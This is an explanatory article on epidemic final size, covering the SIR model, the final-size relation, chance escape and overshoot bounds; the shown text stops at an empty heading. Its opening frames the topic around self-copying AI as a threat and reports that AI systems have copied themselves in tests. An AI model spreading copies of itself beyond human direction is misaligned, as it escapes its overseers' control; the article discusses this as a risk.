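# Epidemic final size: why outbreaks leave some hosts uninfected, and whether self-copying AI would

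## How an outbreak is modelled, and the question of who escapes

In epidemiology, the final size of an outbreak is the share of a population that has caught the infection by the time the outbreak ends. For infections that leave their hosts either immune or dead, standard theory puts this share below 100 per cent, even without vaccines, quarantine or changes in behaviour. *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927) presented the question of why epidemics end as one of the main problems of the subject. Writers of the time usually assumed that either everyone susceptible had already had the disease or the germ had weakened. Kermack and McKendrick showed that an epidemic can end with many susceptible people left and the germ as infectious as it was at the start.

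Some writers treat the record of past plagues as a reason for calm about other things that copy themselves, including self-copying AI. A self-copying AI is a system that installs working copies of itself on further machines without a person directing each copy. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing such systems but adds that "parasites almost never kill off their host populations". Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that human societies have carried on after every natural plague, although he still counts deliberately designed pandemics as a plausible extinction threat. Boudry was answering Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, three researchers who had warned about AI that evolves. They were not reassured, and their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) points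 out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests.

The claim that some hosts survive an outbreak is different from the claim that some never catch the infection. A mild virus could infect every person on Earth and kill none of them, in which case only the first claim would be true. Epidemic theory explains why some hosts are never infected, even if nobody acts to stop the outbreak. Boudry's argument about computers, however, depends on people fighting the virus. In an earlier essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that antivirus makers catch up with a new computer virus long before it is on every computer in the world.

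Computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine over a network, seem to contradict both lines of comfort. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes, before anyone had begun to filter its traffic. Boudry's sentence holds in this case only because most of the world's computers did not run the software that Slammer attacked. The reason a virus might leave a fifth of a city's people uninfected, while a worm infects almost every vulnerable machine, lies in what makes an unopposed outbreak stop.

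### The SIR model

The simplest model sorts hosts into three groups. Susceptible hosts can catch the infection and have not yet done so. Infected hosts have it and pass it on. Removed hosts had it earlier and no longer transmit, because they recovered with immunity or died; the counterpart among computers is a machine that someone has cleaned and patched. Let S, I and R stand for the shares of the population in these groups, so that S + I + R = 1. The initials give the SIR model its name, and three equations describe how the shares change over time:

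dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left-hand side of each equation is a rate of change, so dS/dt is the rate at which the susceptible share changes, and the minus sign means that it falls. The transmission rate, β (beta), is the number of contacts per day in which one infected host would pass on the infection if every host it met were susceptible. Barz, Furlanetto and Sasse (2026), in *Compartmental Epidemiological Models*, calculate β from the number of contacts a host makes per day and the chance that a single contact transmits the infection. Only a fraction S of contacts is with susceptible hosts, so infected hosts, who make up a share I of the population, cause new infections at the rate βSI. The first equation subtracts this term and the second adds it, because a host that stops being susceptible becomes infected.

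The other letter, γ (gamma), is the removal rate, the chance per day that an infected host stops transmitting. A host stays infectious for 1/γ days on average, so if γ is 0.25 per day, the average is four days. The product βI, called the force of infection, is the rate at which a susceptible host catches the infection at a given moment, and it rises with the number of infected hosts.

An infected host that makes β infectious contacts per day for 1/γ days makes β/γ of them altogether. This is the basic reproduction number:

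R0 = β/γ

R0 is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when all the others are susceptible. Barz and colleagues give the example of measles in a closed population without immunity, with β at 1.5 per day and γ at 0.12 per day. Each case then stays infectious for a little over eight days, and R0 is 12.5. R0 depends on the population as well as the virus, because β includes how often people meet. The same virus therefore has a different R0 in a crowded school and in a scattered village. Barz and colleagues warn that published values also depend on the model and the method of estimation.

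R0 describes the beginning. Later on, some contacts go to hosts that have already had the infection, and the relevant figure is the effective reproduction number, the average number of new infections per infected host at a given moment. In the SIR model it is simply R0 × S. The second equation shows why it matters, because one can rewrite it as

dI/dt = γI(R0 × S − 1)

The infected share grows while the effective reproduction number, R0 × S, is above one and shrinks once it is below. Nothing in the first equation can raise S, so the effective reproduction number can only fall, and once it drops below one it stays there.

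### An outbreak with R0 = 2

A model outbreak starts in a community of 1,000 hosts, ten of them infected and the rest susceptible. Each infected host makes two infectious contacts on average, with hosts picked at random, and is then removed. Time is measured in generations. The first ten cases infect a second batch, which infects a third, and so on.

Barz and colleagues give a rule for calculating such an outbreak one generation at a time. The chance that a susceptible host escapes one particular infected host is about 1 − 2/1,000. To stay uninfected through a generation, it has to escape every infected host. With ten infected hosts, the chance of that is about (1 − 2/1,000)^10, which is very nearly e^(−0.02), or 98 per cent. (The number e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms.) The other 2 per cent of the 990 susceptible hosts, about 20, become the next generation of infected hosts.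 Repeating the calculation with 20 infected hosts, then with 37, and so on gives the following course, in averages rounded to whole hosts.

| Generation | New cases | Hosts still susceptible | New cases that each case goes on to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 20 | 970 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 37 | 933 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 67 | 866 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 109 | 757 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 148 | 609 | 1.05 |
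| 6 | 156 | 453 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 122 | 332 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 72 | 260 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 35 | 225 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 15 | 210 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 6 | 204 | 0.41 |

At first the outbreak nearly doubles with each generation, because almost every contact reaches someone new. In generation 6, the 156 infected hosts make about 312 infectious contacts, as many per head as the first ten did, but 55 per cent of these are with hosts that have already caught the infection. That leaves about 141 contacts with susceptible hosts. Some of those hosts get two such contacts but can catch the infection only once, so there are 122 new cases. (The last column is slightly below R0 × S for the same reason, because the susceptible share keeps falling during each generation.) New cases then keep falling, because fewer infected hosts make fewer contacts and most of those contacts are with hosts that have already been infected.

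The outbreak dies out with about 200 hosts still susceptible. The infection has not changed, and the last infected host makes two infectious contacts just as the first did. Kermack and McKendrick explained the turning point in much the same way. They argued that once the susceptible population has fallen far enough, an infected individual is more likely to recover or die than to cause another case.

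In this model, the 200 hosts that escaped infection did so by chance. They were as easy to infect as the other 800 and mixed with them just as freely. They also gained no immunity. If a newly infected host arrived the next day, it would cause about 0.4 new cases on average and the infection would die out, but only because four in five of the hosts it met would be immune. An exact formula gives the number that escape for a given R0, and it can be derived from the equations without stepping through the generations.

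### What Kermack and McKendrick did

Kermack and McKendrick, working at the laboratory of the Royal College of Physicians in Edinburgh, made assumptions about infectivity, recovery and death. From these they derived the condition under which an epidemic can start and an equation for how large it grows. Their model was more general than the SIR equations that usually carry their names, because it allowed the chances of transmitting, recovering and dying to change from day to day during an illness.

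The three equations appear in the 1927 paper as a special case, under the heading "Constant Rates". *On the formulation of epidemic models (an appraisal of Kermack and McKendrick)* (2012) opens by complaining that even experienced experts mistake this special case for the whole model, which suggests that few of them have read the original. R0 is also a later addition. Brauer (2021) notes in *The Kermack-McKendrick Epidemic Model and the Final Size Relation* that Kermack and McKendrick did not use it. They worked with a threshold population density, below which an introduced case starts no epidemic.

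Real infections do not have constant rates of transmission and recovery. A person with influenza does not transmit equally on every day of the illness, and the chance of recovering tomorrow surely depends on how long the person has been ill. Kermack and McKendrick's wider model allows for this variation and still leaves some hosts uninfected, so their escape is not a quirk of the simple equations that assume constant rates.

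### The assumptions

They did need other assumptions, and the SIR model shares them. Four matter most for the question of who escapes.

- The population is closed. Nobody is born, arrives or leaves during the outbreak, so no new susceptible hosts turn up. Barz and colleagues consider this reasonable for outbreaks that are fast compared with the turnover of the population.
- Mixing is even. Every host is equally likely to meet every other, and all are equally easy to infect.
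- Infectiousness is finite. Each infected host stops transmitting at some point, on average after a time 1/γ.
- Immunity lasts. A removed host never becomes susceptible again.

The first of these also involves choosing whether hosts have more contacts in a denser population or the same number at any density. Barz and colleagues show that when the population size is fixed, the two versions differ only in the scale of β. If the infection kills, the population size changes, and the choice can determine whether any hosts escape infection. The SIR equations also describe averages, so they don't capture the role of chance. An infection that starts with only a few cases can die out by chance even if R0 is well above one.

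Kermack and McKendrick compared their constant-rate curve with the weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, and it roughly followed their rise and fall. To apply the curve, they had to assume that plague in people mirrored plague in rats, that all the rats were equally susceptible and equally exposed, and that fleas were so plentiful that the disease behaved as if it passed by direct contact. "None of these assumptions are strictly fulfilled", they wrote, and they warned against deducing the values of the constants from the fit. The match is therefore weak evidence for the model, especially since many other mechanisms would also produce a single hump of deaths.

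Two other standard models change what happens to a host after infection. In the SIS model, infected hosts become susceptible again, so the infection can keep circulating and there may be no final size. In the SI model, infected hosts stay infectious permanently, so γ is zero and there is no removed group. A host that has not yet been infected remains at risk for as long as any infected host can reach it.

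## The final-size relation: how many hosts escape infection

The escape fraction, s, is the share of hosts that never catch the infection, so the final size is 1 − s. In the SIR model, an outbreak that starts from a few cases in a fully susceptible population ends with an escape fraction that satisfies

s = e^(−R0(1 − s))

This is the modern form of Kermack and McKendrick's equation for the size of an epidemic. The unknown s appears on both sides because each host's risk depends on how many others catch the infection. One can derive the relation from the differential equations in a few lines of calculus, or by counting contacts, which makes it easier to see which features of a disease matter.

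### Deriving the relation from the equations

An outbreak has a final size only if it ends. Ma and Earn (2006), in *Generality of the Final Size Formula for an Epidemic*, give a short proof that it does. Adding the equations for S and I cancels the transmission term and leaves

d(S + I)/dt = −γI

The combined share of susceptible and infected hosts therefore falls for as long as anyone is infected. It can't fall below zero, so its rate of decline must approach zero, and the infected share, I, must too.

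The next step is to leave time out and ask how I changes as S falls. Dividing dI/dt = βSI − γI by dS/dt = −βSI gives

dI/dS = −1 + γ/(βS) = −1 + 1/(R0 × S)

The infected share has cancelled out of the right-hand side, so one can integrate with respect to S alone. The integral of −1 is −S, and the integral of 1/S is the natural logarithm ln S:

I = −S + (1/R0) ln S + C

The start of the outbreak fixes the constant C. Almost everyone is susceptible then and almost no one is infected, so S is 1 and I is 0. Since ln 1 = 0, C must be 1, and at every moment of the outbreak

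I = 1 − S + (1/R0) ln S

At the end, I is zero again and S has fallen to s:

0 = 1 − s + (1/R0) ln s

ln s = −R0(1 − s)

s = e^(−R0(1 − s))

If the first cases are too numerous to ignore, Ma and Earn's fuller version applies, which multiplies the right-hand side by the share of hosts susceptible at the start. In the community of 1,000 hosts with ten initial cases and R0 = 2, that share is 0.99 and the solution is s = 0.1998, or 200 hosts. The generation-by-generation table was approaching this number when it stopped at 204.

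### Why some hosts always escape in the equations

One solution of the relation is s = 1, because e^0 = 1. It describes a population with no outbreak. If R0 is above one, there is exactly one other solution, which we can see by plotting the line y = s and the curve y = e^(−R0(1 − s)) for s between 0 and 1.

At s = 0 the curve has height e^(−R0), so it starts above the line. The two meet at s = 1, where the curve has slope R0 and the line has slope 1. If R0 is above one, the curve is steeper there, so it must lie below the line just before s = 1 and must have crossed it somewhere between 0 and 1. It crosses only once, because an exponential curve always bends upwards and so meets a straight line at two points at most, one of which is s = 1. If R0 is one or less, the curve stays above the line until s = 1, and a few initial cases cause no large outbreak.

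The solution below 1 also can't be zero. Since 1 − s is never more than 1, the exponent is never lower than −R0, and therefore

s ≥ e^(−R0)

The right-hand side is above zero for every finite R0. But as the removal rate γ approaches zero, R0 = β/γ grows without limit and the guaranteed minimum approaches zero, so a separate section covers hosts that never stop transmitting.

### Counting contacts instead

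*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the same relation without differential equations. Suppose an outbreak among N hosts infects a share 1 − s of them. Each infected host makes R0 infectious contacts on average before its removal, so together they make R0(1 − s)N contacts. If every contact reaches a host picked at random, it misses any particular host with probability 1 − 1/N. A host escapes if all the contacts miss it, and the chance of that is

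(1 − 1/N)^(R0(1 − s)N) ≈ e^(−R0(1 − s))

All hosts run the same risk, so in a large population the chance of escaping equals the share that escapes, which is s. With R0 = 2, for example, 797 infected hosts out of 1,000 make 1,594 contacts, or 1.594 per host. The chance of receiving none is e^(−1.594), or 20.3 per cent, which matches the 203 hosts that were not infected. (Contacts with hosts that had already caught the infection are part of the count, although they cause no new cases.)

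*Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme, 2025) calls the relation a "probabilistic consistency condition". The quantity R0(1 − s) is the force of infection added up over the whole outbreak. Any value of s implies a total force of infection, which in turn implies a chance of escaping infection. The correct value of s equals the chance of escape it implies.

The count starts from the number of infected hosts, which itself depends on where the contacts fall. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) avoids this apparent circularity by fixing the contacts in advance. Before the infection arrives, one draws an arrow from each host to every host it would infect if it caught the disease. The infection then spreads along the arrows from the first case. In the primer's example with twelve hosts, an infection that starts with host 6 reaches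 five others, while one that starts with host 9 reaches only two. Tracing the arrows backwards from a host shows which first cases would lead to its infection. Host 4 catches the infection if the first case is host 4 itself or any of seven others, and otherwise it escapes.

In a large, evenly mixed population, the number of arrows pointing at a host follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, with mean R0. A fraction e^(−R0) of hosts therefore has no incoming arrows and can be infected only as the first case. With R0 = 2, this fraction is 13.5 per cent. Another 6.8 per cent of the population has incoming arrows but escapes because all of them come from hosts that also escape.

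No formula in elementary functions gives s, but the same picture leads to a way to calculate it. For R0 = 2, setting s = 0 in the right-hand side gives 13.5 per cent, the share of hosts with no incoming arrows. Substituting that result for s gives 17.7 per cent, which also includes the hosts whose incoming arrows all come from the first group. Further rounds give 19.3, 19.9 and 20.2 per cent, and the values converge to 20.3 per cent.

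### How many escape at each value of R0

| R0 | Escape fraction s | Never infected in a city of one million | Share with no incoming arrows, e^(−R0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82.4% | 824,000 | 33.3% |
| 1.5 | 41.7% | 417,000 | 22.3% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 203,000 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 59,500 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 7,000 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 45 | 0.0045% |

Some hosts escape infection in every row, but the number varies widely. At R0 = 1.5, more than two in five people are never infected. At R0 = 10, only 45 people in the whole city escape. In the measles example of Barz and colleagues, with R0 at 12.5 and no prior immunity, the relation predicts that about four people in a million escape.

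Small errors in R0 considerably change the share of hosts that escapes infection at the top of the table. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* uses estimates of 1.4 to 1.8 for COVID-19. By the final-size relation, the share of the population escaping an unopposed outbreak would fall from 49 per cent at 1.4 to 27 per cent at 1.8.

These shares are smaller than the share still susceptible at the herd immunity threshold, where each case begins to cause fewer than one new case on average, because infections continue for a while after that point. As the last column of the table shows, from about R0 = 5 upwards nearly every host that escapes has no incoming arrows, so e^(−R0) is a good approximation to s.

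### What the relation does not depend on

The final size depends only on the average number of infectious contacts a host makes in total, not on when it makes them. If β and γ both double, R0 stays the same, and the outbreak reaches the same final size in half the time. An infection with R0 = 2 leaves a fifth of hosts uninfected whether the outbreak lasts a month or several years.

A latent period, during which a host has caught the infection but can't yet pass it on, makes no difference to the final size either. Ma and Earn treat it as a stage of infection with a transmission rate of zero, so it adds nothing to the total. *Indication of demographic and epidemiological data on early-stage risks* (2026) finds the same in a model with separate age groups, where the incubation rate affects the timing of epidemic waves but doesn't affect the final size. In *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like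 models*, the parameters for hospital and intensive care determine the clinical burden without changing the number of infections.

The length of the infectious period may also vary from host to host. To show this, Ma and Earn divide the equation for S by S itself and integrate over the whole outbreak, which gives

ln s = −β × (total time that hosts spend infectious)

with the total expressed per member of the population. If T is the average infectious period, a share 1 − s of hosts spends T days infectious on average, and the total is T(1 − s). The way individual periods scatter around T has no effect on this sum. Since βT is R0, the final-size relation follows, and it holds for every distribution of infectious periods that has a finite average.

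Diekmann and colleagues obtain the result for Kermack and McKendrick's more general model, in which infectivity varies over the course of an infection. They describe an infection by a function A(τ), the expected contribution to the force of infection from a host that caught the disease τ days ago. R0 is the population size multiplied by the area under the graph of A. The shape of the graph influences how fast the outbreak grows, but the final size depends only on the area. Particular choices of A give the SIR model and what they call a "gigantic collection" of other compartmental models. *The effect of patterns of infectiousness on epidemic size* reports parallel results for models in which chance plays a part.

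Super-spreaders need not change the final size. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, a few people infected many times more people than the average patient did. Ma and Earn assign each newly infected host a random transmission rate, drawn from any distribution, and derive the same final-size relation, with R0 calculated from the average rate. Every host in their model is equally likely to catch the infection, so the infected hosts are a representative sample of high and low transmitters. In a large outbreak, their average transmission rate is therefore close to the population average.

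Ma and Earn extend the result to a country of separate cities whose residents sometimes meet. The extension requires the transmission rate per resident, added up over contacts in all cities, to be the same in every city. They consider this realistic for large cities, since a resident of Boston probably meets about as many people in a day as a resident of New York.

### Where the relation fails

The relation can fail if some hosts have more contacts than others before they are infected. Ma and Earn give the example of a sexually transmitted disease with a core group of people who have many more partners than others. People in this group are more likely both to catch the infection and to pass it on, so the infected hosts are no longer a fair sample of the population. Differences between age groups have a similar effect, because young children come into closer contact with their classmates than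 adults do with people of their own age.

Both examples violate the assumption of even mixing. *Positive feedback loops exacerbate the influence of superspreaders in disease transmission* (2023) describes a model in which the relation fails for another reason. Super-spreaders tend to turn the people they infect into super-spreaders, and this feedback makes the final size larger.

Changes during the outbreak cause a different problem. According to *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread* (2016), one can derive a final-size relation this way if the chance that one host would transmit to another doesn't depend on when the first host is infected. This means it must be possible to draw the arrows before the outbreak begins. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* describes how ordinary caution violates this condition. If people avoid contact once they hear of many cases,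 someone infected early is more likely to infect a susceptible person than someone infected at the peak is.

Ma and Earn expect small seasonal changes in contact to shift the final size only slightly, but they note that control measures like those used against SARS could change it dramatically. In that case, the relation should use the reproduction number after lasting measures have begun. The relation also fails if new susceptible hosts keep appearing, through births or because immunity fades quickly.

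They nevertheless conclude that, for a new respiratory infection, only a better estimate of R0 is likely to improve a forecast of the final size. That seems too confident for an infection that frightens people, since their own list of exceptions includes how people respond to an infection. The relation is safer as a description of what happens if nobody responds.

Uneven contact changes how many hosts escape, but it does not by itself reduce the number to zero. In *A final size relation for epidemic models*, Arino, Brauer and colleagues derive a relation for a general class of models, including some with several types of susceptible host. The age-structured model in *Indication of demographic and epidemiological data on early-stage risks* has one equation for each age group, in which the logarithm of the ratio of the group's size to the number that escape equals a sum of finite terms. If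 nobody in a group escaped, that logarithm would be infinite, so every group keeps some uninfected members. However, these equations assume that each group's size is constant.

### When the equations leave less than one host

A share can be as small as one likes, but the number of hosts that escape has to be whole. With N hosts and a large R0, the expected number that escape an outbreak that takes off is about

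N × e^(−R0)

Among 8 billion people, an R0 of 12.5 would leave about 30,000 uninfected, and an R0 of 20 would leave about 16. The expected number of uninfected people falls to one when R0 equals the natural logarithm of 8 billion, about 22.8, and is below one at higher values, although the equations still give an escape fraction above zero. That threshold is 13.8 for a city of a million and 6.9 for a community of 1,000. These figures assume that everyone mixes evenly, so they don't account for people on remote islands or others whom the infection can hardly reach.

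An expected number of one does not mean that exactly one host escapes. According to Ball and Neal (2004), in *Poisson approximations for epidemics with two levels of mixing*, Daniels showed in 1967 that the number of escapers is approximately Poisson under certain conditions, and Sellke gave the first rigorous proof in 1983. If b stands for N × e^(−R0), the chance that exactly k hosts escape is about

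e^(−b) × b^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For k = 0 this gives e^(−b), the chance that nobody escapes. Ball and Barbour (1990), in *Poisson approximation for some epidemic models*, extended Daniels' result to a wider model and estimated the size of the error. Much of their proof consists of showing that the number of hosts that escape a severe epidemic is essentially the number of isolated points in a random diagram of arrows. Each host has a small chance of receiving no arrows, and these chances are almost independent, which are the circumstances in which a Poisson distribution arises.

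The limit theorem applies when b approaches a fixed value as N grows, which requires R0 to increase with the logarithm of N. If R0 instead stays at 2, the number of escapers grows in proportion to N and the theorem does not apply.

Ball and Neal check the approximation against exact probabilities that Becker and Hasofer had calculated for outbreaks that infect everyone.

| R0 | Number of hosts | Exact chance that everyone is infected | Poisson approximation |
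|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 78.9% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 200 | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| 6 | 600 | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 100 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

The approximation e^(−R0) is close to the escape fraction at R0 = 6 but poor in relative terms at R0 = 3. At R0 = 6, the most likely outcome among 100 hosts is that all are infected. For 8 billion evenly mixed people, the Poisson formula gives a 44 per cent chance that nobody escapes at R0 = 23 and about 90 per cent at R0 = 25. The SIR model therefore does not guarantee that anyone escapes, and whether someone probably does depends on how R0 compares with the natural logarithm of the population.

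### Outbreaks that die out early

The figures so far describe outbreaks that take off. *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (2018) notes that in the differential equations, every introduction takes off if R0 is above one. But an infection can also die out early by chance, and *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* gives the probability of this as 1/R0 for a single initial case and constant rates of transmission and recovery. With R0 = 2, half of all introductions fail, usually because the first few cases recover before passing the infection on.

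Outbreaks that die out early raise the average share of hosts that escape infection. If half of introductions leave nearly everyone uninfected and the other half leave 20 per cent uninfected, the average is about 60 per cent, three times the figure from the final-size relation. The gap almost disappears when an outbreak starts with ten cases, because it then dies out early only if all ten chains of infection do, which happens about once in a thousand introductions.

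In *The deterministic Kermack-McKendrick model bounds the general stochastic epidemic*, Wilkinson, Ball and Sharkey (2016) proved that, for constant rates and any finite population, the SIR equations underestimate the expected number of susceptible hosts in the model with chance, both at every moment after the start and at the end. Mathematicians had long conjectured this. The proof was easy for the SI and SIS models, where the number of infected hosts follows directly from the number of susceptible hosts. It was harder for the SIR model because some hosts are removed, so the number of susceptible hosts doesn't determine the number infected.

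Wilkinson and colleagues avoided the obstacle by using an intermediate set of equations, which physicists had developed for epidemics on networks. These equations treat a host's chances of avoiding infection from each of the others as independent. Wilkinson and colleagues showed that this approximation gives too few susceptible hosts, and that the SIR equations give fewer still. *The relationships between message passing, pairwise, Kermack-McKendrick and stochastic SIR epidemic models* (2016) extends the bound to outbreaks whose starting conditions are random.

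The theorem is about averages, and it offers little reassurance once an outbreak is large. Wilkinson and colleagues note that if both the population and the initial number of cases are large, the difference is small relative to the population. When outbreaks start from a few cases, the equations still describe the expected course of those that take off. At R0 = 23, a single case introduced among 8 billion evenly mixed people would fail to start an outbreak about once in 23 times. The average number of people who escape would therefore be about 350 million, even though an outbreak that took off would usually leave at most one person uninfected.

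## Overshoot: infections after the outbreak has peaked

In the community of 1,000 hosts with R0 = 2, new cases began to fall after generation 6, when 453 hosts were still susceptible. About 250 of them caught the infection before the outbreak died out. Overshoot is the share of the population that becomes infected after the outbreak passes the herd immunity threshold.

The threshold follows from the equation for the infected share. At its peak, I is neither rising nor falling, so dI/dt = 0:

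βSI − γI = 0

S = γ/β = 1/R0

The share of hosts no longer susceptible at that moment is 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. It is 50 per cent for R0 = 2 and 80 per cent for R0 = 5.

### Why infection continues past the threshold

Past the threshold, each infected host causes fewer than one new case on average, but this can still add up to many cases if many hosts are infected. Diekmann and colleagues describe a "large reservoir" of infected individuals at this point. Its size comes from putting S = 1/R0 into the equation I = 1 − S + (1/R0) ln S, as *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025) does:

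I at the peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

With R0 = 2, 15.3 per cent of the population is currently infected when the outbreak reaches the threshold. These hosts infect, on average, slightly less than one other host each, and the new cases infect others in turn, at a falling rate. By the end, another 29.7 per cent of the population has caught the infection, which raises the total ever infected from 50 per cent at the threshold to a final size of 79.7 per cent.

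With R0 = 5, 47.8 per cent of the population is currently infected at the threshold, but only 20 per cent is still susceptible. Nearly all of that 20 per cent later catch the infection, so the overshoot is 19.3 per cent of the population and the final size is 99.3 per cent.

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infected at the peak | Final size | Overshoot | Overshoot as a share of all infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
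| 1.1 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 17.6% | 8.5% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 6.3% | 58.3% | 24.9% | 43% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 15.3% | 79.7% | 29.7% | 37% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 94.0% | 27.4% | 29% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 47.8% | 99.3% | 19.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 67.0% | 99.995% | 10.0% | 10% |

(Rounding makes some rows look off by a tenth of a point.)

The threshold has a different effect if a population reaches it before the infection arrives. If R0 is 2 and vaccination has made half of the hosts immune, a few introduced cases do not start a large outbreak. But when an outbreak itself has infected half of the hosts, many of them are still infectious.

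### Why the outbreak ends below the threshold number of susceptible hosts

Suppose that the susceptible share never fell below 1/R0. In the equation dI/dt = γI(R0 × S − 1), the bracket would then never be negative, so the infected share could never decline. But it has to return to zero, as Ma and Earn's argument showed. The susceptible share must therefore drop below 1/R0 at some point, and since nothing in the model can raise it again, it ends there:

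s < 1/R0

The effective reproduction number after the outbreak, R0 × s, is therefore below one, and a new introduction can't start another large outbreak while immunity lasts. With R0 = 2, it is about 0.4, so one introduced case leads to about 1.7 cases on average, counting itself. With R0 = 5, it is only 0.035.

This protection also depends on even mixing. *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks* (Ueki, Thompson and Banaji, 2026) simulated outbreaks in populations made up of linked groups. When the links were weak or few, outbreaks often died out after infecting only some of the groups. A later introduction could then start a large outbreak in the others, so the end of an outbreak in such a population is not evidence of herd immunity.

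### The peak, the threshold and the end

An outbreak peaks when the most hosts are infected and ends when none are, while the threshold is a level of immunity. The peak and the threshold are easy to confuse because they coincide in the SIR model. Diekmann and colleagues point out that this is a special feature of that model. For example, if infected hosts go through a latent period, the number who are infectious can still be rising when the population crosses the threshold.

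Even in the SIR model, the number of new infections per day peaks earlier than the number of infected hosts. New infections occur at the rate βSI, which peaks when S − I = 1/R0. With R0 = 2, this happens when 36 per cent of hosts have been infected, well short of the herd immunity threshold of 50 per cent. A fall in daily infections therefore doesn't show that a population has reached herd immunity. Infections can also fall because people become more cautious, even while most of them are still susceptible.

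In a divided population, infections can keep rising after the average effective reproduction number falls below one. Ueki and colleagues found this when they simulated an outbreak in five weakly linked groups of 1,000 hosts. Their average included groups the infection had already passed through and groups where it had hardly begun.

In the SIR model, a population reaches herd immunity when infections peak, and with R0 = 2 almost 30 per cent of the population catches the infection after that. People confuse this threshold with the end of the outbreak, as when *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* states that a population reaches herd immunity at the final size.

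### The largest possible overshoot

Overshoot is small when R0 is close to one and small again when R0 is very high. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that it never exceeds 29.84 per cent of the population, a value it reaches at R0 = 2.151. The proof starts from the definition:

overshoot = 1/R0 − s

Both terms depend on R0, so the next step is to eliminate it. Rearranging the final-size relation gives R0 = −ln s/(1 − s), and therefore

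overshoot = −(1 − s)/ln s − s

This is now a function of s alone. It approaches zero at both ends of the range, as s goes to 1 (R0 close to one) and as s goes to 0 (R0 very large), and it is positive in between. To find its maximum, one sets the derivative to zero, which gives

(ln s)² = ln s − 1 + 1/s

Apart from s = 1, where there is no outbreak, the only solution is s = 0.1664. Putting this value into the two formulas gives an overshoot of 0.2984 and an R0 of 2.151. About five in six hosts have caught the infection by the end of the outbreak.

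Overshoot is largest at intermediate values of R0 because it requires both infected hosts to transmit the infection and susceptible hosts to catch it. Few hosts are infected at the peak when R0 is just above one. When R0 is very high, the infection has already reached most of the population by the peak, and the overshoot can't exceed the fraction of hosts still susceptible, which is 1/R0.

Overshoot's share of all infections falls steadily as R0 rises. As R0 approaches one, the share approaches one half, because a very small outbreak is nearly symmetrical, with about as many infections before the peak as after it. The first row of the table is consistent with this limit. Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly state that overshoot makes up the entire outbreak in this limit, but their own formula for the ratio gives one half.

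The bound also holds for Kermack and McKendrick's more general model, provided the threshold is defined as the share of hosts that would need to be immune beforehand to prevent an outbreak. This definition is needed because the number infected may not peak when that share of hosts has been infected.

### Vaccination, other transmission rules and networks

Vaccination lowers the largest possible overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues show that if a share V of hosts is fully immune before the outbreak, the maximum is (1 − V) × 29.84 per cent of the population. With 30 per cent vaccinated, it is 20.9 per cent. This maximum occurs at an R0 of about 3.07, because only 70 per cent of contacts are with unvaccinated hosts.

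Vaccination during the outbreak lowers the overshoot too. Suppose that susceptible hosts are infected at a rate βI and vaccinated at a rate λI, both of which rise with the number infected, I. Then a fraction β/(β + λ) of the hosts who leave the susceptible group do so by infection, and the overshoot is multiplied by this fraction. Nguyen and colleagues found no formula for vaccination at a constant rate per susceptible host, but the overshoot in their numerical results stayed below the original bound.

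Nguyen (2023), in *Upper Bounds on Overshoot in SIR Models with Nonlinear Incidence*, replaced S in the transmission term βSI with other functions of S. His method works as long as new infections remain proportional to I, because dividing one equation by the other then cancels I, as it did in deriving the final-size relation. With e^S − 1 in place of S, a rough stand-in for the effect of super-spreaders, the largest overshoot is 29.6 per cent, at β/γ = 1.7. Nguyen calls this ratio R0, but in his model the first case infects (e − 1)β/γ hosts, or about 2.9. The overshoot also stays large over a wider range than in the ordinary SIR model. If the first case infects five others on average, it is about 26 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the ordinary model.

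No comparable theorem exists for contact networks, but Nguyen simulated outbreaks among 200 hosts with an average of seven contacts each. When hosts had similar numbers of contacts, the average overshoot reached a maximum of around 30 per cent, and some individual outbreaks exceeded the bound by chance. This maximum was lower when contacts were more uneven. At high transmission rates, however, moderately uneven networks had more overshoot than even ones. The infection reached well-connected hosts early, which brought the outbreak's peak forward, and then spread slowly among hosts with few contacts.

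Other routes of transmission can also shift infections to the period after the peak. In the cholera model of *Coupling plankton and cholera dynamics* (2025), raising transmission through zooplankton by 50 per cent increased infections before the peak by 7 per cent and the overshoot by 30 per cent.

### What a temporary cut in contact can achieve

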